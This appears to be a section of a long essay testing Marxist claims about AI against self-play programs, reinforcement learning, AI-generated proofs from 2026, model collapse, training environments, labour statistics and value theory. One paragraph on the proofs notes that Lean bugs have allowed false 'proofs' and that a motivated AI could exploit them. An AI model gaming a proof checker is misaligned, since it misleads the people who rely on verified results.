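The loop works because looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network learns from a somewhat stronger version of itself, one with extra computing time. Each game's result also keeps the network and the search from reinforcing a shared mistake indefinitely, because a bad strategy loses games however highly the network scores it.

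### From AlphaGo to MuZero

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind later trained a larger network for longer, then applied a more general version of the algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

| Program | What it learned from | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol |
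| AlphaGo Zero | Rules and self-play | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Rules and self-play | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Rules and self-play | Passed Stockfish in 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Rules and self-play | Passed Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |

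Stockfish and Elmo were leading programs built with a great deal of human expert knowledge. AlphaGo Master used the same basic algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

To compare imitation with self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

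AlphaGo Zero discovered several corner sequences that professionals use, although it later played previously unknown variations more often. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero also found the 12 most common human chess openings by itself. People and programs arrived at these moves separately, because they are good moves, but someone who had seen only the finished programs might well have concluded that they had copied people. This is a further reason not to infer a machine's origin from its likeness to human work.

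DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, planned without the rules that AlphaZero used to work out what position each imagined move would lead to. Instead, it learned to predict the consequences that mattered, such as the reward and the likely winner. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. It still had to get the legal moves at each turn and the final result from the real game.

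Self-play programs depend on human labour, but depending on labour is different from imitating it. A defender of the labour-imitation view can reply that the programs could not exist if people had not invented Go, written its rules, designed the algorithm and built the chips. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. But the engineers whose dead labour is in those chips may never have played Go, so that labour cannot be where the program's knowledge of Go came from. Writing a game's rules does not make someone the source of its strategy either, just as the inventors of chess do not deserve the credit for every good game played since.

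The games therefore show that the claim about content is not true of all machine learning. But they so far show little about the systems firms want to use at work, because few jobs have complete rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming come closest to games, because a computer can often check an answer without being able to find it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained using such checks, without the usual worked examples beforehand. The base model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program rewarded correct results in the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely.

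On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the model's share of correct first attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being shown examples of either. But its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, and DeepSeek added readable examples when it trained the main version, DeepSeek-R1.

Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, also trains a model without human-written problems. The same model sets programming puzzles and solves them. A puzzle might involve predicting a short program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle if its attempts to solve it always succeed or always fail. Otherwise the reward is one minus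 the success rate, so a puzzle that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard but within reach. Training raised one model's average on a set of coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, slightly ahead of similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-written problems.

The word "zero" means something different here. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas both of these language models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, including mathematics and computer code. Reinforcement learning might only be bringing out abilities the models already had.

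Yue and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original base models solved as many problems or more. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training could therefore greatly improve the first attempt without making any new problem solvable. However, researchers at Nvidia found later that year that longer training did let a model solve some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. A language model's gains from reinforcement learning seem to depend on the amount of training, and the training runs in both studies were small compared with those of the leading companies.

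### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372. OpenAI told reporters that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also supplied versions of many results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

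One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate a wide range of optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper that night and told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with so much repetition that a checker can test it by looking at only a few places. Moshkovitz called this one "alien craziness" and said it was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had.

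Her judgement is a first impression of a paper she found almost unreadable, and Aaronson wrote that nobody yet understood the proof. It still matters, because she knew the existing constructions well enough to recognise an unfamiliar one. She also complained that the paper mentioned much earlier work without explaining why the model could use it. The model had evidently learned from human research and then produced something that research did not contain. People were still adding to that research. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

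Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √n. The new proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) takes its title from "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for models that supposedly only stitch together text from their training data, which Aaronson uses as a joke. He notes that several AI results without Lean certificates have had to be retracted, but none with one.

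A proof that nobody had written cannot have been in the training data. Models are also not limited to reproducing the published consensus. Quanta Magazine reported that AI had helped discover a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

The proofs are much weaker evidence against the claim about content. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model took from human papers and how much it learned by trial and reward. Some results clearly drew on existing work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

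The same is true of OpenAI's construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts reviewed the construction in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that it rests on earlier work which OpenAI did not properly credit. This is close to what Marxists mean when they say that AI companies appropriate the general intellect. The complaint is about credit and ownership, however, and would be just as serious if the model were highly original. Human mathematicians also learn nearly everything they know from other people, and we do not usually conclude that they only imitate.

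Even in mathematics, someone has to decide what to check and keep the checker sound. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission then passed. Aaronson adds that bugs in Lean have in the past allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs.

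### Model collapse

Pasquinelli bases his claim about fresh data on model collapse, the loss of quality in models trained repeatedly on other models' output. He says language models are already "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of it. Since AI text spreads across the web and into the next models' training data, he expects companies to compete for writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He compares model collapse with Marx's falling rate of profit because he sees both as cases of a system using up the living labour it depends on.

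His source is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. They took a small language model, trained it on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain village, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 texts for its successor, the probability that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor has no text to learn about the village from. Each new generation runs the same risk with all other rare material.

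But in the main experiment each generation's output replaced the human text, and developers have no reason to throw away their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the damage was much smaller. Later in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that, for a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's output is instead added to a pool that still contains the original data, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Their experiments with language and image models followed the same pattern. These findings support keeping the human data a developer already has, but they do not show that a model needs a constant supply of new human data.

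Self-play is an even harder case for Pasquinelli. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games against itself, with no human data, so it should have been especially prone to collapse. It improved because every game ended in a result that the network did not control. In Shumailov's experiment, nothing separated good output from bad, so each model inherited the previous one's errors. A developer can use the rules of a game, a proof checker or a running program to make that separation, then train on the output that passes. The comparison with the rate of profit fails here because the check adds new information without new human writing.

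Pasquinelli is right that models need fresh data to keep up with current events and language. A model can't learn from self-play who won yesterday's election or what slang teenagers now use. It needs recent records of what people have done, either in its training data or by looking them up. But a model can improve at mathematics without such recent information.

### Is the data running out?

In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (June 2026), Vinícius Portella, a writer who draws on Pasquinelli, saw signs that OpenAI was running out of useful text to collect, that its approach was giving diminishing returns, and that synthetic material was spoiling the data for future models. He also wrote that these models cannot "reason in any meaningful sense of the term".

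Portella cites no measurements for the shortage, but in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. The supply of text for pre-training may well be tightening, but this matters less than it once did because gains now come increasingly from the later stages of training that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

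Four months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released its 372 results. At least in mathematics, they refute the prediction that a shortage of text would soon stop progress. They also make Portella's remark about reasoning very hard to defend, because they include a proof that experts had sought for 24 years.

### Experts who build training environments

Much of life has no equivalent of Lean, because a computer cannot test whether a eulogy is moving or a pay settlement is fair. In such cases, developers rely on people's judgements or on models trained to predict those judgements. To extend reinforcement learning to office work, companies therefore pay people to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of grading them. A simple one might be a copy of an online shop, where an agent has to buy a pair of socks and a program checks the order.

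This had become a substantial business by 2025. In September, TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Mechanize was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments. It also cited a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for a project to automate junior bankers' work. These experts earn far more than most data labellers, but they too supply living labour for training.

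Their work is better evidence for Pasquinelli's metric theory than the perceptron is. A banker who breaks a company valuation into tasks and writes down what counts as a good answer is dividing a job and measuring it so that a machine can learn to do it. The resulting test defines the goal but may leave the method open, so a model can pass it by imitating the banker's spreadsheet or by using a method no banker would use. The division of labour influences what the model learns to do, but the design of the network and its training algorithm can remain the same for banking, chess or anything else.

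### How each claim fares

Self-play cannot refute Pasquinelli's claim about the origins of machine learning, because that claim is historical. Even if a program learned none of its Go strategy from people, its architecture might still derive from a method for measuring them. His case depends on his documentary evidence, and he could now look for a more recent kind of evidence in training environments.

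The claim about content is false of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so it is false as a general account of machine learning. It is still largely true of language models, which start with human text and would have little to build on without it. Reinforcement learning adds to what they get from that text, but researchers have not yet settled how much.

Models can surpass human work, as they have done first in board games and now in mathematics. They still need fresh human work where a task depends on current events or where only people can judge the result. Pasquinelli's claim that AI depends on living labour holds in those areas, but this dependence can change, because companies are paying experts to turn their judgement into tests. A former bank analyst writes such a test once, and a developer can then run it millions of times.

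## Is AI becoming an infrastructure that lets capital do without people?

Pasquinelli expects that AI will always need workers. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that capital is trying to escape its need for workers, and that AI on its present course will make humanity obsolete unless a communist revolution prevents it. All three were at the University of Western Ontario in Canada, where Steinhoff was a doctoral student.

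Khreiche (2020), in a *Book Review* for the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, explains that the book argues against two groups of left-wing writers. It criticises Astra Taylor and others, who emphasise the hidden workers behind supposedly automatic systems, for underestimating the technology. It also criticises "left accelerationists" such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who want to take automation out of capitalist hands and extend it, for being too optimistic.

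They call the present stage "actually-existing AI capitalism". In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford told Brian Justie that AI in this period does only narrow tasks but is already used to organise social media feeds, financial activity, workplace monitoring, welfare systems and policing. A few giant companies direct its development, with help from governments that want it for national security.

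### The means of cognition

Marx distinguished the particular conditions of production, which belong to one firm, such as a mill's looms, from the general conditions that firms share, such as the canal that carries the mill's cloth. In an interview with DigiLabour, *Dyer-Witheford* (2019) gives roads, canals and sailing ships as the general conditions of merchant capitalism, and steam power, railways and later electricity as those of industrial capitalism. He adds that general conditions need not be free, since railway tycoons made fortunes from the railways.

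The first chapter of *Inhuman Power* asks whether AI could become the next infrastructure. It cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called AI "the new electricity", and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who predicted "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". A firm that buys a program to read invoices has only mechanised a task. But if insurers, farms and hospitals all relied on the same cloud services for perception and language, and planned their work around them, AI would be part of the environment in which every firm operates. *Inhuman Power* calls this the "means of cognition", by analogy with Marx's means of communication and transport.

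They see two forces pushing in this direction. Governments subsidise AI for economic and military reasons, and the largest companies give away many of their programming tools. Outside developers then improve the tools without pay and get used to working on the companies' platforms, where the companies can sell them computing power.

However, the comparison with railways and electricity does not support the forecast that people will become obsolete. Both became general conditions of production while employing huge numbers of workers. An economy can depend completely on a technology that creates jobs, so AI could become infrastructure without making people obsolete. The forecast therefore depends on a further premise, that AI differs from earlier infrastructure because it supplies perception and reasoning, which employers could previously get only by hiring someone.

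### Does AI meet the definition?

AI would count as a general condition of production only if it were used across most of the economy and firms depended on it. It could meet these conditions whoever owned it, just as a railway can be run by a public body, but the book's political argument depends on a few companies owning AI.

AI is spreading fast from a low starting point. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. According to figures in The Fulcrum's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, half the employees in technology used AI frequently, as did 34% in professional services and 32% in finance, but use among production and front-line workers had hardly changed in two years. Electricity spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer*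 (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it twenty years later.

There is less evidence that businesses depend on AI. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the companies want to sell AI that other businesses "cannot do without on a day to day basis". Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots saved their Danish users about 3% of their working time. Most firms could manage without a tool like that. But the data come from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work on a programming task for hours, and software companies probably depend on AI much more now. Businesses certainly depend on the cloud. A fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia in October 2025 took down banking, messaging and gaming services for hours, but most of them failed because they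 lost ordinary computing, not AI.

The Marxist argument is strongest on ownership. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in a worldwide sample of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Businesses can download some capable models for free, but they still have to own or rent the chips to run them.

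By these measures, AI is close to being a general condition of production in software but far from it in construction or nursing. *Inhuman Power* (2019) presented the infrastructure thesis as a possibility and described any such transformation as being in its earliest phases.

### A slow tsunami

Marx used the term "surplus population" for people capital does not need at a given moment. He argued that they are still useful to employers because they hold wages down and are available when business picks up. *Inhuman Power* considers what happens if capital no longer needs to rehire them.

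Dyer-Witheford told Justie that AI would hollow out wage labour in a "slow tsunami", with each recession or financial crisis bringing another wave of automation. Between waves, jobs would be partly automated, with truck drivers accompanying convoys of automated vehicles, for example, or a shrinking call-centre staff filling in for the software. Most people would still have jobs, but insecure ones that needed less skill and mattered less to production. He called the result "a labor force without force". Early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories, and he thinks AI capitalism may reverse the process by gradually discarding the workers that capital took centuries to assemble.

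Capital becomes autonomous, in this account, without anyone planning it. Each firm automates to keep up with its rivals, and the total effect is a system that needs fewer people. An obvious objection is that somebody has to buy the goods. Marx divided output into consumer goods and means of production, such as machinery, and firms buy the machinery from each other, so sales could in principle continue while the workers' share of purchases shrank. David Ricardo had already seen where this might lead. If machinery did all the work, he wrote in the early nineteenth century, only people with capital could consume anything. (Whether such an economy could still produce surplus value depends on whether an AGI would itself count as labour.)

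Dyer-Witheford's forecast of slow and uneven decline is hard to test, because he can treat a year of full employment as a lull between waves. But it does imply that, over several business cycles, workers should receive a smaller share of income and find it harder to win anything by striking.

### The quarrel with the autonomists

Many Marxists expect new technology to strengthen workers. In 1960s Italy, the *operaismo* ("workerism") movement treated machinery as a management weapon, but its successors, including Antonio Negri and Michael Hardt, are far more hopeful about computers. They argue that capital is losing control of "immaterial labour", such as programming, design and communication.

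Steinhoff reconstructs their reasoning in his doctoral dissertation, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019). On this account, workers absorb digital tools and skills until they are partly merged with the machines, which lets them organise their own cooperation across networks without a manager. Capital can then only take a share of what they produce, as a landlord does, and workers use their new independence to acquire still more technology. These writers therefore locate the general intellect in people. *Inhuman Power* puts it back in the machines, as Marx did, and says the purpose of AI development is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

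Dyer-Witheford once shared the optimistic view, and admitted to DigiLabour that this called for some self-criticism. He thinks the view suited the internet of the 1990s, before Google, Amazon and Facebook consolidated their control over it. He also rejects the accelerationists' programme of automation plus a universal basic income, because people living on that income would have no bargaining power against the companies that owned the machines.

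His alternative is refusal, which includes strikes by delivery riders, protests by technology workers against military contracts, and campaigns against facial recognition and discriminatory algorithms. He thinks refusal must come before any collective control of AI, because the companies are already designing their commercial priorities into it. The authors differ about what should follow. Some are interested in a communist form of transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits, while Dyer-Witheford leans towards "degrowth", a planned reduction of economic activity that would leave less for AI to do.

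Refusal fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the book predicts that this need will fade. If that prediction is right, refusal can succeed only for a limited time, and workers would have to act before most of them had felt much harm.

### Inside the AI industry

If immaterial labour were becoming independent anywhere, it should be happening among the people who build AI. Steinhoff tested this by interviewing ten workers and five chief executives at AI companies between July 2017 and January 2018. He developed his dissertation's argument in *Automation and Autonomy* (2021).

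Steinhoff found that the workers had limited freedom. One lead scientist said the company chose the projects but he had "complete autonomy" over how to carry them out. Many teams used Scrum, a method in which programmers choose their tasks from a list, commit to finishing them within a few weeks and report at a short daily meeting. Managers could follow all this in project-tracking software, which offered time logs and automatic screenshots. Steinhoff concludes that companies supervise this work closely because they do not yet understand it well enough to prescribe each step.

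Machines were already doing some of the work of designing neural networks. An engineer designing one has to choose how many layers it has, how they connect and how fast it learns, which one of Steinhoff's interviewees called a "dark art". Automated machine learning, or AutoML, generates many candidate designs, trains and scores them, and keeps the best. It skips the study of how people do a job, which came first in Babbage's needle factory and under the "scientific management" of the early twentieth century. Steinhoff calls this "synthetic automation" in DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry* (2021), because it relies on data that doesn't come from observing workers.

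Steinhoff's idea of synthetic automation is a counterexample to the labour theory of Pasquinelli, a fellow Marxist. An AutoML system that finds a good network by trial and error has not copied the engineers' division of labour, though people still set the goal and the range of designs to search. AutoML also covered only a small part of data scientists' work. Steinhoff cites a 2016 survey in which they spent 60% of their time cleaning and organising data, and 7% building training sets and refining algorithms.

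Steinhoff interviewed only fifteen men, none of them among the low-paid workers who label data, so they cannot represent the industry. But their testimony does show that well-paid employees with scarce skills were still working to their employers' plans, which casts doubt on the autonomists' claim. Steinhoff concludes that the autonomist school "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". The interviews support his denial of autonomy better than his claim of obsolescence, since his subjects were in great demand. One programmer, though, was already worried enough about automation to be applying for a doctorate in mathematics, which he thought machines would take longer to master.

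### From production to circulation

Dyer-Witheford's next book on the subject, *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2025), written with Alessandra Mularoni, puts less emphasis on the replacement of workers. They argue that the big American technology companies mainly automate circulation, the process of turning goods back into money by selling them. Google and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, and Amazon's warehouses move goods that other firms have made. They tell readers to "think bots rather than robots" in *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* (2025).

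In Marx's theory, selling adds no surplus value, but faster selling lets a business use the same capital more often. Suppose a manufacturer has £100 tied up in production and stock and makes £10 each time it sells everything. If that takes six months, it earns £20 a year. If targeted advertising and quick delivery cut the time to three months, it earns £40 without extra capital. The manufacturer would be willing to pay a technology company part of the extra £20.

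This explains Meta's profits better than a theory about replacing labour would. Sansom (2026), in *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, finds the book's economic explanation for the companies' rapid growth convincing, but objects that it blurs the difference between Meta and a company like Apple, which sells many physical products. He also thinks its proposal for "biocommunism", in which computers would allocate resources within ecological limits, deals too neatly with possible bias in the calculations.

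The theory fits generative AI less well. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni describe it as a circulation technology that companies now sell as a commodity and put back into production. Generative AI did grow out of data that platforms had collected, and it writes plenty of advertisements, but a model that writes software or proves theorems is doing productive work in the ordinary sense, which the 2019 book explains better. The later book, *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, is also more tentative about where AI is going. In an extract, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni allow that generative AI "will simply not work out" and that its failure could burst a financial bubble.

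### Have workers begun to lose their place?

The best evidence of displacement concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

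If AI is the cause, employers are reducing their workforces by hiring fewer beginners, which is close to the gradual process Dyer-Witheford described. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Other researchers found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out an average change of more than 1% in earnings or hours. Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

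Overall, American hiring has been very weak. The country added 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026. These figures come from an op-ed warning about AI by McNerney (2026), a California state senator, who acknowledges that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates. Tighter immigration policy reduces the number of people looking for work, so slow job growth does not necessarily mean that employers want fewer workers.

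Workers' share of income has fallen as well. In December 2026, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the share is below half for the whole year, it will be the first time since records began in 1929. *Inhuman Power* would predict this, but the share can fall without anyone being replaced. It falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour rises by 2.1% and real pay per hour by 1.1%, a share of 50.1% drops to 49.6% with everyone still at work. The share can also fall when companies buy many short-lived chips, because gross income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out.

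Productivity is harder to reconcile with the book's argument. If firms were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour worked should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that it had grown by 2.1% in a year. That is about the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

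### The stagnation view

Some Marxists had long doubted that automation was behind bad jobs. Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019) explains the shortage of good work differently, starting from the identity that employment growth roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, employment grows by 1%. If output growth then falls to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, employment shrinks by 1% a year, even though technology is improving half as fast as before.

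Benanav thinks this happened to manufacturing. From the 1970s, too many countries were producing for the same world markets, so profits fell, firms invested less and output grew more slowly. Few people who could not find factory work could afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure or part-time service jobs, and the weak demand for labour appeared as underemployment. In *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020), Jason Smith makes the related argument that care, cleaning and catering are difficult to mechanise, and that the people who crowd into them keep wages so low that employers have little reason to try, as with Marx's English stone-breakers.

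Dyer-Witheford accepts much of this. In an exchange with Justie, he cited Smith on the increasingly strange service jobs that people take when they have to sell their labour power. But he and Smith disagree about the cause. Faster growth should bring good jobs back if the cause is stagnation, but it could come without them if the cause is AI.

The American figures for 2025 do not look like the stagnation Benanav describes. The 181,000 new jobs added only about 0.1% to a payroll of roughly 159 million. But productivity grew by 2% or more, so output must have grown at about that rate too, and a lack of growth cannot explain the lack of jobs. Productivity is also rising faster than the 1.5% a year it averaged between 2007 and 2019, the years before Benanav and Smith wrote. Their point about cheap labour still holds for most of the service sector. An AI that drafts contracts does not raise a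 hospital cleaner's wage above the cost of a robot. If it pushes junior lawyers into lower-paid work, it may even hold wages there down and make robots harder to sell.

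## Could an AGI create value, or only cheapen production?

Many Marxists expect that profit would disappear if AI replaced nearly all workers, even though farms and factories could turn out more goods than ever. Following Marx, they measure value by labour time and hold that only people who sell their labour power produce surplus value, while machines merely pass on their own value. *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence* applies the claim about machines to AI, stating that machines, "however advanced, do not create value on their own". On these premises, if machines did all the work, there would be no surplus value and therefore no source of profit.

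In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), the economist Branko Milanovic accepts that this would happen under complete automation, and that capitalists would then stop investing, but he doubts automation will be complete. He expects people to pay more for nursing, sport, fine cooking and very good teaching as machines take over other work, so that a second, labour-intensive sector grows beside the automated one.

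The two sectors would share the surplus value, because investors move their money to wherever it earns most until both sectors earn the same rate of profit. Suppose the automated sector has a capital of 100 and no employees. The human sector also has a capital of 100, spends 80 of it on wages and produces a surplus value of 80. The common rate of profit is 80/200, or 40%, so the automated sector makes a profit of 40 without creating any surplus value. If the automated sector's capital grows to 900 while the human sector stays the same, the rate falls to 80/1,000, or 8%.

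On this account, an AI company with few employees and huge profits is not evidence against Marx's theory, because its profit could come from workers elsewhere. This makes the theory very hard to test until automation is almost complete.

### Why machines might add no value

The best-known defence of the premise about machines is *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, an essay from the 1990s by the American philosopher George Caffentzis. He recalls that when he was a student, he heard experts predict that machines would soon leave people wondering how to fill their free time. Experts were still predicting this thirty years later. Caffentzis thought they overlooked how automation in one industry goes together with labour-intensive work in another, as Milanovic would later argue.

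Caffentzis defended Marx by arguing that labour differs from machinery in that workers can refuse to work. He did not rely on a skill that machines lack, because Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that a single simple type of machine can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out as rules. Mental work is therefore no safer from machines than manual work.

The blogger Sandwichman (2016) recommends the essay in *Post Post Work Post* and adds an argument about power, in which wealth is command over other people's time. A robot doesn't want time off, so its owner takes nothing from it by making it work.

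Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, also defends Marx but rejects the argument from refusal. Profit stops when workers strike, but also when machines break down. The ability to refuse explains why value sometimes fails to appear, but Wright wants to know why it appears when people work.

Wright tests any answer with a thought experiment. A taxi driver sits in a box where the passengers cannot see who is driving. A robot then replaces the driver, and it costs exactly as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. Fares, costs and profits all stay the same. If the driver created surplus value and the robot does not, something must explain the difference. Wright considers the usual Marxist explanations and finds none of them adequate. One is that people make machines, but he objects that they have always used earlier machines to do so.

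In Wright's example, demand for restaurant deliveries then rises. Human drivers notice and start carrying meals between fares, while the robots carry on as before. Wright says that people have "universal causal powers" and machines only particular ones. In his view, a machine can keep profits at their existing level for a time, but only people can find ways to raise them.

Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that this misrepresents Marx. Another critic in the same magazine points out that Marx assumed capitalists, not workers, introduce new technology. In Marx's theory, someone who does the same job in the same way for ten years produces surplus value every working day. Wright has also conceded a lot, because if robots can maintain a firm's profits even for a time, human work does not produce those profits from day to day.

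Wright's defence also depends on what machines can do, which he accepts may change. He imagines "hybrid capital", machines adaptable enough to create surplus value until they become obsolete, and thinks machines fully equal to people would probably not obey us. He later replied to a critic in Cosmonaut that even with more adaptable robots, people would create the new surplus value by reprogramming or replacing them. That reply is weaker now that machines can also program well.

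### Kjøsen's proletarian machine

Kjøsen, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, thinks Marx was wrong to reserve labour for human beings. In *Human Material in the Communication of Capital* (Kjøsen, 2013), he asked whether Marx's economics could work without giving humans a privileged place. He published his argument about AGI in German in 2018, as *Traumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?* ("Do androids dream of surplus value?"), and it reappears in the third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labor".

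Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the structure in his mind. People can also switch from one kind of work to almost any other, which bees cannot do. *Inhuman Power* applies this distinction to software. AlphaGo played moves that commentators would have called creative in a person, but it could only play Go, so on this view it did not labour. An AGI could learn new jobs as a person does, so Marx's distinction would no longer give a reason to deny that it labours.

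The book does not conclude from this alone that an AGI would create value. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed summary of the book, an AGI that a company bought and put to work would still be fixed capital, which lowers the labour time that goods require. Marx's wage worker is legally free to sell labour power and also "free" of any property that would make selling it unnecessary. To become variable capital, an AGI would likewise have to be a legal person with nothing to sell except its capacity to work, and it would have to buy its own electricity and computing power. It would compete for jobs with people and other AGIs, and keep its software up to date as workers keep up their skills.

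Capitalism could then continue with no human workers. Humanity might end up "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital", a phrase Khreiche quotes from the book.

The chapter's "perfect machine", by contrast, copies itself from raw materials and never wears out, as in the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata. It would contain hardly any human labour and so would pass on hardly any value. It could make everything else cheaper indefinitely. An AGI that stayed someone's property could do this too, however intelligent it was.

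### A horse, a slave and two AGIs

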